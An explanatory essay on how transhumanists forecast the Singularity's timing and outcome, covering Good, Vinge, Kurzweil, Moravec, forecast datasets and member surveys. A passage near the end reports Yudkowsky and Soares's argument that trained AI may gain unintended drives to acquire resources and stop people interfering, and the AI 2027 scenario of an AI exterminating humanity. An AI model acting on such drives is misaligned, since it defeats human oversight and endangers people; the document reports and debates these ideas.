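# What Transhumanists Expect of the Singularity: When It Will Come and Whether It Will Go Well

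## What the Singularity means and who expects it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Writers differ on which part of that definition is essential. Since the 1990s the idea has received the most attention from transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. A transhumanist need not expect a Singularity, however. In his *Transhumanist FAQ*, the movement's standard introduction, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) reported that transhumanists differed widely in how probable they thought a Singularity was, though almost all who expected one expected it within the century.

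The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said that it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was hopeful about the outcome, and opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He had been less decided in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead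 to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, attached the word "Singularity" to this prospect. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first use of the idea in print, but it spread through a paper he wrote for a NASA symposium ten years later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and described four routes to it: computers that outthink people, large networks that "wake up", interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The last two routes enhance humans, which matters for later surveys because most of them ask only about AI. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in history, but Vinge thought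 he had meant ordinary technical progress. In Vinge's view, progress without superhuman intelligence would produce a glut of technical riches but no break in history.

### Three meanings and the dates they give

By 2007 people were using the word "Singularity" for at least three different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who had argued about the subject online for a decade, sorted these claims into schools of thought and described a modest and a strong version of each.

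The first school is accelerating change. Its modest claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in one lifetime. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. The second school is the event horizon, represented by Vinge. Its modest claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than new gadgets alone would. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything after such minds appear, since predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. The third school is Good's intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky himself defended. Its modest claim is that smarter minds will make still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each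 improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until intelligence reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions of these claims contradict one another, though the modest versions are mutually supportive. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the event horizon claim that the future beyond that point is unpredictable. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds have taken it over. Bostrom argued similarly in the FAQ that abruptness and unpredictability need separate arguments, because a change can be abrupt without being unpredictable.

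The date someone gives for the Singularity depends on which of these meanings they use. Under accelerating change, the forecaster chooses a threshold and finds the year when the curve reaches it. LessWrong's wiki puts Kurzweil's date of 2045 in this category. Under the event horizon, the date is the year of the first mind smarter than a human, however it is created. Under the intelligence explosion, the date falls some time after that mind appears. How long after was a main point of dispute when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea for two weeks on a transhumanist mailing list.

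The economist Robin Hanson quoted a calculation of Yudkowsky's there. Suppose that computers reach human level around 2035 and take over the work of making computers faster, and that each doubling of speed costs them two years of their own thinking time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The computers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

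2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On these assumptions, computing power grows without limit by about 2039. Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching drop in hardware's doubling time, so more thinking does not produce proportionally faster doublings. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate feedback and did not think the scenario plausible. Hanson also estimated that if computers came to dominate the economy while computing power kept growing at its usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years in modern times. Hanson's economy could fairly count as a Singularity in the sense of accelerating change, but not in the sense of an intelligence explosion.

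Other contributors to the same debate disagreed much more widely. Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets already do things no single mind can grasp, so in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the Singularity has already happened. Michael Lorrey thought it never will, because people's foresight grows with their intelligence and the horizon recedes as they approach it. Yudkowsky said that, given computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project-scale effort, he could have a superhuman AI running within five years, with the Singularity following between an hour and a year later. Much of this disagreement is about what "Singularity" means rather than how fast technology will advance.

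Polls have the same problem. In early 2002 a poll asked extropians, the libertarian wing of the movement, when they expected the next "major breakthrough or shakeup" that would radically reshape humanity's future. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) reported the average answer, 2017, under the heading of the Singularity. But a medical breakthrough or an advance in nanotechnology also counted as an answer, so 2017 is not an estimate of when machines would surpass people. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguished an explosion that needs only AI-driven improvements in software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. On this account, AI will probably automate software work first and chip production last, so two people with identical views about technology could still name different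 years if they meant different types of explosion.

### The groups

The extropians came first. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California, and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. More's principles for the movement included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". The group was active mostly on its mailing list, and most members never met another extropian in person. Hughes found that they were strongly libertarian and tended to dismiss talk of catastrophe, because they thought either that the dangers were easy to fix or that the rewards were worth the risk. Their numbers dwindled in the 2000s.

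Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 (Hughes gives 1997). They wanted it to be open to transhumanists of all political views and more academically respectable than earlier transhumanism. Its founding declaration, unlike the extropian principles, listed the extinction of intelligent life through a disaster or war involving advanced technology as a possibility to plan for. The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009, the same year that libertarians and singularitarians competed for seats on its board.

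Singularitarians expect a Singularity and think it is very important to prepare for it or shape it. Their largest organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose intellectual leader was Yudkowsky. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute worked on "friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that stay safe for people as its abilities grow. Kurzweil, who co-founded the business-minded Singularity University, is also a singularitarian but is much more optimistic about what is coming. Hughes writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012) that most singularitarians expected the Singularity by 2050, but only a minority of transhumanists did. The finding about transhumanists is more informative, because the one about singularitarians is close to true by definition.

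Technoprogressives are left-leaning transhumanists who believe public policy must ensure that new technology is safe and its benefits are shared. The sociologist James Hughes set out the position in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, and he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies as its intellectual base. Much of what outsiders know about the politics of transhumanism as a whole also comes from Hughes, who is describing his opponents when he calls libertarians and singularitarians escapist.

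The rationalist and effective altruist communities grew partly out of these circles. Rationalists, who study how to reason and decide better, first gathered around *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, and from 2009 around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do the most good per dollar or hour. Their movement took shape around 2010 at the University of Oxford, which also housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and it adopted his argument that preventing human extinction deserves special priority. The movement has other roots too, chiefly in the campaign against global poverty, and many effective altruists have no particular view of the Singularity.

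These groups overlap most among their leaders. Bostrom co-founded both the WTA and the technoprogressives' institute. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who helped to write the WTA's founding documents, all posted to the extropian list, and the Extropy Institute became an affiliate of the WTA. Ordinary members overlap less. A technoprogressive may care about access to medicine and regard the Singularity as a distraction, and a LessWrong reader may worry about AI every day without wanting to live for ever or identifying as a transhumanist. A survey of one group is therefore poor evidence about another, even if they share founders.

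### When it comes and how it turns out

Whether the Singularity will come soon and whether it will go well are separate questions, since an answer to one does not settle the other. Kurzweil expects it soon and welcomes it. He foresees human and machine minds merging by mid-century, with very long lives and an end to hunger. An engineer might also expect superhuman AI soon, in the 2030s, but fear it because she believes nobody will be able to control it. A biologist might think the brain is so complex that machines will not match it before 2200, but look forward to that day because people will by then have enhanced themselves enough to keep up. Her colleague might accept the same date but dread it because he expects rival states to build the machines in an arms race.

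The Singularity Institute described the timing of an intelligence explosion and its outcome as separate questions. It did not know when the explosion would occur, and it did not see its job as predicting a good or bad result, since trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. Individuals sometimes link the two questions. I. J. Good thought that people needed an ultraintelligent machine early in order to survive, which makes delay dangerous, while someone who thinks that safety research needs decades will consider haste dangerous. A researcher can detect such views about how timing affects outcome only by asking about each separately.

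Whether the Singularity goes well also depends on the standard used to judge it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, keynote speaker at the first extropian conference in 1994, expected robots to supersede the human race and regarded them as humanity's children. Hughes quotes him as saying that what matters in the long run is what is left over. Moravec could choose "human extinction" on a questionnaire that lists it as the bad outcome without thinking it bad.

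### Medians, and the people who say "never"

A third question is whether the Singularity will happen at all. Vinge allowed in 1993 that it might not. He wrote that if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, hardware could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress might level off before machines became intelligent. In the 1998 debate he ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely of his scenarios, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of the software.

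Such doubts complicate the usual way of summarising a survey, which is to give the median year, with half of the answers before it and half after. Suppose that five people answer 2035, 2045, 2060, 2100 and "never". If the pollster counts "never" as later than any date, the median is 2060. If the pollster drops it, the median falls between 2045 and 2060, and the group seems to expect the event sooner only because the sceptic was left out. The extropians' average of 2017 has the same defect, because the 21% who expected no such event gave no year to include.

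A single person's forecast raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that the Singularity ever happens, spread evenly from 2030 to 2090 at one percentage point a year. Her conditional median, the year by which she thinks it is 50% likely to have happened if it happens at all, is 2060, when half of her 60 points have accrued. But her total probability is only 30% by 2060 and does not reach 50% until 2080. A second person who gives only a 45% chance, spread evenly over the same years, has the same conditional median but never reaches 50%.

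| Chance that it has happened by | 60% ever | 45% ever |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 15% | 11.25% |
| 2060 (conditional median) | 30% | 22.5% |
| 2080 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 2090 | 60% | 45% |

If *p* is the chance that it ever happens, the total probability on this spread reaches one half in the year 2030 + 30/*p*, provided that *p* is at least 0.5. That year is 2060 if *p* is 1 and 2090 if *p* is 0.5. People asked "when will it happen?" tend to give the conditional median, while those asked "by what year is it at least 50% likely?" tend to give the later year, or no year if *p* is below 0.5. Comparing answers to the two questions can therefore show a twenty-year gap between people who hold the same views.

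Most polls of transhumanists use a self-selected sample, because the organiser posts an open invitation and counts whoever replies. People who often think about the Singularity are more likely to answer than people who find the subject tiresome. Using a median does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. In the extropian poll of 2002, more than 80% of respondents were men and more than half were under thirty. The replies alone cannot show whether this was true of the whole mailing list or only of its keenest readers.

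## Dated forecasts by leading figures

Writers whom transhumanists read published dated forecasts well before anyone polled transhumanists. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge based his thirty-year forecast of 1993 on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event he forecast happened before 2005 or after 2030. When he annotated the essay in 2003, he still thought the range reasonable.

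In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the computing power of a human brain by 2010. In *Robot* (1999), he expected robots with human-level intelligence by 2040. In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, gave 2021 as the year of the Singularity. Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set out a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of this century. Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains, gave no single year in *The Artilect War* (2005), but he expected a conflict over superhuman machines before the end of the century. More and Kurzweil compared their dates in a long written exchange, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002).

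| Forecaster | Event | Date | Expected outcome | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Good, if the machine stays docile | Missed |
| Moravec (1988) | Supercomputer with a brain's computing power | By 2010 | Robots succeed humanity | Hardware arrived, a human-level mind did not |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Uncertain, with extinction possible | Open |
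| Yudkowsky (1996) | Singularity | 2021 | Welcome | Missed |
| Bostrom (1998) | Superintelligence | First third of the century, but under 50% by 2033 | Left open | Open |
| Moravec (1999) | Robots with human-level intelligence | By 2040 | Robots succeed humanity | Open |
| Kurzweil (2002) | Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | People and machines merge | Open |
| Kurzweil (2002) | Singularity | About 2045 | People and machines merge | Open |
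| More (2002) | "Posthuman Singularity" | 2020 to 2100, best guess mid-century | An end to ageing and death | Open |
| De Garis (2005) | Machines far beyond human intelligence | This century | A war that kills billions | Open |

Good and the young Yudkowsky were wrong about the date. Moravec's first forecast also failed, even though computers became fast enough by his estimate. He had put the brain at about 10¹³ calculations per second, and by 2010 the fastest supercomputer was more than a hundred times faster than that, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person. Vinge's forecast range has four years left. AI systems now outperform specialists at many tasks, but there is no general agreement that any of them exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual work.

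Kurzweil forecasts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models have already fooled judges in five-minute versions, but no machine has yet passed the harder version that Kurzweil has in mind, on which he has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

### The argument from hardware

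Most of these dates rest on the same idea, that AI will come soon after computers match the brain's computing power. Kurzweil spelled the calculation out for More. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He then fitted a curve to the price of computing over the twentieth century. By his account, computing power had doubled every three years early in the century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002, so he assumed that the growth rate would keep increasing. On that curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049.

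Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power can be challenged, but changing it has little effect on his dates. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he supposed, his formula moves the first date only from about 2023 to about 2032. His price curve has turned out to be the weaker part of the forecast. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale for $1,599 in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations a second at ordinary precision, or about 400 times fewer per dollar than the curve required for 2023. The low-precision arithmetic that AI programs now use narrows the gap but does not close it.

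Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not be enough. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, with scientists working out how each region operates and copying it. In 2002 he counted at least two dozen regions, out of several hundred, that researchers had already modelled satisfactorily, and he thought 2029 was a conservative date for modelling the whole brain. Neuroscience has not kept to that schedule. Today's language models learn from huge quantities of text, and their design draws little on detailed maps of the brain. If a machine does pass his test by 2029, his date will have been right even though he was largely wrong about how it would happen.

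Kurzweil and Moravec also disagreed about whether computing power would grow very fast but stay finite, or become infinite at some date, as in a mathematical singularity. Both assumed that the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *W*, accumulates in proportion to computing power, *V*. Leaving out constants, d*W*/d*t* = *V*. Kurzweil first supposed that computing power is also proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *W*. Under these assumptions, computing power grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

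Moravec replied in an email of February 1999 that this was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. One invention might halve the work an algorithm needs, a second might double the computation from each circuit element, and a third might double the number of elements. Together they give an eightfold gain. Moravec therefore tried *V* = e^*W*, which does become infinite at a definite time. The two men agreed that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But a much weaker assumption has the same result. If power rises as the square of knowledge, then

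d*W*/d*t* = *W*², so *W* = 1/(*T* − *t*),

which is infinite at time *T*. Any power of *W* greater than one leads to a similar result. Kurzweil noticed that his own model would produce the square if spending on computers grew in step with knowledge. He nevertheless treated exponential growth as the conservative case and assumed that real growth would stop short of infinity. Nobody in 2002 could measure how power depends on knowledge accurately enough to tell an exponent of 1 from one of 1.1, so the equations are poor evidence for either view.

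### Doubts inside the movement

Max More accepted much of this but expected a slower transition. He expected a "surge" in which people become posthuman in stages over a historically short period, rather than a runaway AI that leaves humans behind. A surge need not involve infinite change. He thought very long lives would probably come before superintelligence.

His main objection to Kurzweil was that inventing a technology is quicker than putting it to use. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity showed up in the mid-1990s, because firms first had to reorganise. As a consultant he had watched good customer-relations software fail in company after company, usually because managers had planned badly or left employees' incentives unchanged. He also thought that programming tools were improving slowly, and that the slower parts of technology would hold back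 the faster ones. He could not model these obstacles, which might delay the transition by anything from two years to twenty.

Kurzweil answered that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the underlying trends. But he also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. He did not seem to notice how much this supported More's point that progress is uneven.

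Most of the disagreement between More and Kurzweil came from comparing the dates of two different events. More had thought Kurzweil expected a posthuman transition by 2030, about twenty years before More's own best guess. Kurzweil explained that 2029 was his date for a machine to pass the Turing test, and that he expected the Singularity around 2045 because biotechnology, nanotechnology and other technologies would need longer to mature. That left a gap of about five years between their forecasts.

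More was also worried about how a fixed date would affect believers. He described "Passive Singularitarians" who treat the Singularity as salvation that others will deliver, and he complained of life-extension enthusiasts who neither exercised nor ate well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. He also pointed out that someone who expects 25 more years of recognisably human life has less reason to save heavily than someone who expects 50.

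Some of these doubts go back to 1998, when Hanson invited written comments on Vinge's concept. In response, More argued that superintelligent machines would still have to work through an economy of slower people, firms and supply chains. Hanson also doubted runaway feedback because inventors tend to use up the easy improvements first. Another contributor thought that most of humanity would take no part. In this contributor's view, anything that grows explosively on paper meets resistance in practice, such as equipment failures and power cuts, and the few who raced ahead would still have to protect themselves from everyone left behind.

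The movement had still not agreed on a date a decade later. In October 2009, more than 800 people attended the fourth Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute organised in New York. Forbes (2009) reported Kurzweil's date of 2029 and others' view that machines would need another 40 to 100 years, which would mean 2049 to 2109.

### The engineers' verdict in 2008

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional association of electrical engineers, gave much of its June 2008 issue to *The Singularity* (2008), which brought together neuroscientists, roboticists, journalists and Vinge himself. The editors' skeptical introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, compared singularitarians' hopes of uploading their minds with humanity's long-standing wish to escape death. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the whole story of the singularity simple and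 wrong.

The issue also included a two-page table, *Who's who in the singularity* (2008), in which Paul Wallich colour-coded prominent people by their views. He coloured Bostrom green, for a "true believer" who thinks it will happen within thirty years, but correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033. The label was just about compatible with the quotation, since thirty years from 2008 is 2038, but it presented an author who was probably undecided as convinced. Bostrom also disowned the "central argument" that the table attributed to him, that people would one day regret not having brought the Singularity about sooner. Readers could make the same mistake about his 1998 paper, since making a case for superintelligence by 2033 does not mean he thought it likely.

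In a companion feature, the magazine asked well-known technologists and scientists whether the Singularity would happen. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, and the psychologist Steven Pinker both answered "never". Moore's answer is awkward for anyone who derives a date from his law, though he admitted he could not say why he felt that way.

The science journalist John Horgan made the most detailed case for delay. He estimated that the brain's quadrillion connections, each active ten times a second, perform 10¹⁶ operations a second. This was almost the same as Kurzweil's figure, and Horgan expected supercomputers to exceed it within a decade. But he objected that such figures leave out how neurons encode information, which neuroscientists did not know. Some thought that the rate of firing mattered, others the exact timing or the synchrony of many cells. The neurobiologist Steven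 Rose suspected that the brain computes far more than such counts suggest, a possibility Vinge had allowed in 1993. This is a strong argument against copying the brain by 2029, but a much weaker one against building AI in some other way.

Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who study consciousness, objected on different grounds. They thought that conscious machines were possible but a very long way off, and they proposed testing a machine by showing it a picture and asking it to describe the scene concisely. No machine in 2008 came close, and they called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Commercial AI models now describe pictures routinely, so the sceptics' record needs the same scrutiny as the enthusiasts'. Whether those models are conscious is a separate question, and it does not bear on Good's and Vinge's definitions, which concern only a machine's intelligence.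 Nine years later, the magazine put the question to Hanson, Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, and opinion was as divided as ever, as the title *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) suggests.

### What they expected to follow

Kurzweil expects a good outcome because he thinks people will build machine intelligence from human designs and knowledge of the human brain, then increasingly merge with it. He objected to More's phrase "the remaining human future" because he considers people after the Singularity still human, though no longer biological. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a profile of Kurzweil, contrasts this picture with the hostile computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

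However, the merger has to happen in time. Kurzweil expects machines to match people in 2029 and the Singularity to follow about sixteen years later. In those years, people must gain a far better connection to computers than any that existed when he made the forecast. Horgan reported in 2008 that surgeons still had to drill through the skull to implant electrodes, which risked infection, and that singularitarians were relying on microscopic robots to replace the electrodes. If the machines improve faster than the connection does, the result will be closer to what Moravec expected. Kurzweil himself did not present human values after the Singularity as guaranteed, telling More that they are something "we need to strive for".

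Moravec thought of robots as humanity's children, so the prospect of them superseding us did not distress him. They would carry on human culture, and parents do not consider it a tragedy when their children succeed them. In *Robot*, he imagined people living for a time in comfortable retirement, funded by taxes on robot-run companies. His argument assumes that this kind of descent is enough to make the robots' future valuable to us. Someone who thinks it also matters what the robots want, or whether they feel anything, could accept all of Moravec's predictions without sharing his contentment.

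De Garis expected people to cause the disaster before the machines were finished. He divided humanity into "Cosmists", who would see building godlike machines as a duty, and "Terrans", who would think the risk of extinction too great to allow it. The Terrans would have to strike while the machines were still weak enough to stop, and the Cosmists would know this and prepare. He thought billions would die in a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons. His argument holds only if neither side can accept a compromise, such as a long delay or a project under joint control. Despite his forecast, he sympathised more with the Cosmists.

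Yudkowsky changed his mind about the outcome more than anyone else in this section. In 1996 he wanted the Singularity as soon as possible, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute to speed it up. He assumed then that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also discover what is right and do it. He later concluded that intelligence and goals are separate, so a machine could be far smarter than people and not care about them at all, and he turned to the problem of building AI with safe goals. Outsiders sometimes missed this change. Horgan, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, recalls that a 2008 interview went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

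Yudkowsky's present view is the title of his September 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train a modern AI system until it behaves well, rather than designing its goals line by line. Training can leave the system with drives that nobody intended and that appear only when it has new options. A superintelligent system with such drives would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering. People would not get a second attempt, because the first failure would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to developing superintelligence. They do not say when it will arrive, and they think the outcome is easier to predict than the date.

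Critics most often attack the last step. They argue that if capability rises gradually, developers will meet many small failures first and can learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fixes that work on weak systems may fail on a system strong enough to defeat its makers. Neither side can safely run an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

Kurzweil kept both of his dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and was still defending them in 2025. Bostrom was for a decade the best-known academic voice on the dangers of superintelligence, but in a 2026 paper on its optimal timing he stressed the harm of delay. He argued that without superintelligence, people alive today will die of old age and disease, so for them even a considerable risk of catastrophe may be worth taking, just as a patient with a fatal illness may choose dangerous surgery. He recommended moving quickly towards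 the technology and then pausing before its full deployment. His conclusion applies to people alive today. Counting future generations, who would never be born if humanity died out, would favour more caution.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, treats its dates as provisional. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a company that automates its own programming during 2027 and reaches superintelligence soon afterwards. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and the AI exterminates humanity. In the other, they slow down and some people stay in control. By the end of 2025, the group had a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model did, but the group was no less worried about what would follow. It revised its forecasts again in April and August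 2026.

### Collecting the predictions

Famous forecasts are easy to cherry-pick, whether by sceptics listing failures or enthusiasts listing near misses. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to avoid this by analysing every prediction that two researchers for the Singularity Institute could find. The collection contained 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some sort of date for AI comparable to a human mind.

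Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If someone had named a year with 50% probability, he used it. For a range he took the midpoint, rounded down, and for a group of experts he took the median expert. If a forecast gave a date only for something slightly below or above human level, he used that date unchanged. These rules are reasonable but can distort. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, a year he never singled out. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, later revised the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same.

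Vague wording is still a problem. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, compiles a more recent list, and one reader objected that some of the claims were weaker than they sounded. An AI that can do work that takes a Nobel laureate a few hours or days might not be able to make a discovery that takes a laureate years.

The coded dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Yet 34 of the 95 predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the decade. One explanation is that forecasters favour dates near enough to make their work seem important but too distant to be refuted during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence for this. They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, which suggests that later forecasters may have been making the same errors. However, the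 collection omits the views of many early sceptics because, as Armstrong noted in *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?*, they tended to call AI impossible instead of giving a date.

A second suspicion is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, who collected public predictions of when people would upload their minds into computers and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The two years reportedly matched in every case, but nobody kept the data.

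Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they collected. If the Maes-Garreau law held, the predicted dates would cluster around the predictors' expected years of death, but only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years. An earlier analysis of 37 predictions found 6, or 16%. AI Impacts reasoned that if people predict dates near the end of their own lives, older people should predict shorter waits, but it found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

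That is good evidence against the law for human-level AI, but it is less conclusive for the Singularity. Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, but uploading or a cure for ageing might, so wishful thinking could affect those dates more strongly. More, at least, recognised the temptation. He noted that he would be in his eighties or nineties by the date he thought most likely, and hoped he was being too pessimistic.

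### Experts, futurists and authors

The best-known result of the 2012 study, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how a prediction was justified, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. An expert who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and someone outside the field who relied on experts could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. It does not affect the lifetime test or the overall cluster, which do not depend on that column.

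AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted people by what they worked on, using data cleaned of duplicates and survey results. The groups' predictions since 2000 differ a good deal. Each predicted date is the earliest year by which the person's statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not.

| Group | Number of people | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
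| Researchers working on general AI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The groups are so small that two or three more replies could shift the top or bottom row by decades. The 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher rests on somewhat more data and has two plausible explanations. People who work on general AI may know more about its prospects, or the field may attract people who already think success is near, in which case its members would be optimistic even if each had judged the evidence honestly. Armstrong redid his own graph with these categories and found that 54% of general-AI researchers' predictions and 47% of futurists' fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions.

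The same kind of selection affects all public forecasts. Someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in two hundred, so public forecasts are likely to skew early. AI Impacts looked for this effect by comparing the public statements with seven sets of survey or interview answers from similar people. The survey median was later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts put the typical difference at around a decade, in the expected direction, though its size is uncertain with so few comparisons.

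Prominent authors are not a representative sample of any community, and their forecasts are not independent of one another. Vinge had read Good, Kurzweil corresponded with Moravec, and Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil all compared the brain with the same improving hardware, so an error in that comparison would affect all three. Their books show which arguments transhumanists had heard, but not how many transhumanists were convinced.

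## Surveys of transhumanist organisations' members

Ordinary members of transhumanist organisations were usually asked to agree or disagree with a single sentence written by someone else, whereas Kurzweil and More could explain at length what they meant by a date. James Hughes ran three surveys of the World Transhumanist Association's (WTA) members. He dates them to 2003, 2005 and 2007, although *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) had dated the first to 2004. More than 1,100 members answered the first two. By his account, they roughly reflected the whole membership, 45% of whom lived in the United States.

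One aim was to find ten statements that people could use to test whether they were transhumanists, so Hughes picked the ten that most members endorsed. Members most often endorsed a right to use technology to extend one's mental and physical capacities (95%). Ninety-two percent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80% thought the same of living for hundreds of years or longer. Seventy-eight percent would consider uploading their minds to a computer if that were the only way to continue as conscious persons. Nearly all respondents (96%) agreed with at least half of the list.

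None of the ten statements mentions a Singularity or gives a date. Most concern what people should be free to do or what would be good if it happened, and a member could agree with all ten while believing the technologies involved are centuries away. The closest to a forecast is the statement, which 94% agreed with, that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage by being open to it than by trying to ban it. This only compares two policies, so someone who thinks humanity's chances are poor under either could still agree.

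The 2007 survey did include a forecast. The WTA had about 5,000 members by then. The figures on what they expected come from a critic, Jesse Reynolds of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against many uses of human genetic engineering. He discussed the results in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (2008), written the day after the WTA published them. The figures on politics and religion come from Hughes (2012). Neither man says how many members replied, so the response rate can't be calculated from their accounts. Reynolds noted that 90% of respondents were men. Over the three surveys, Hughes found twice as many left-wing members as conservative and libertarian members combined, which makes the WTA very different from the extropians.

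### What "cataclysmic" meant

Almost a third of respondents in 2007 predicted that "emerging technologies will cause an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds emphasised the word "cataclysmic" and concluded that a large minority of transhumanists seemed happy to promote technologies that they expected to have dramatic, widespread and negative results.

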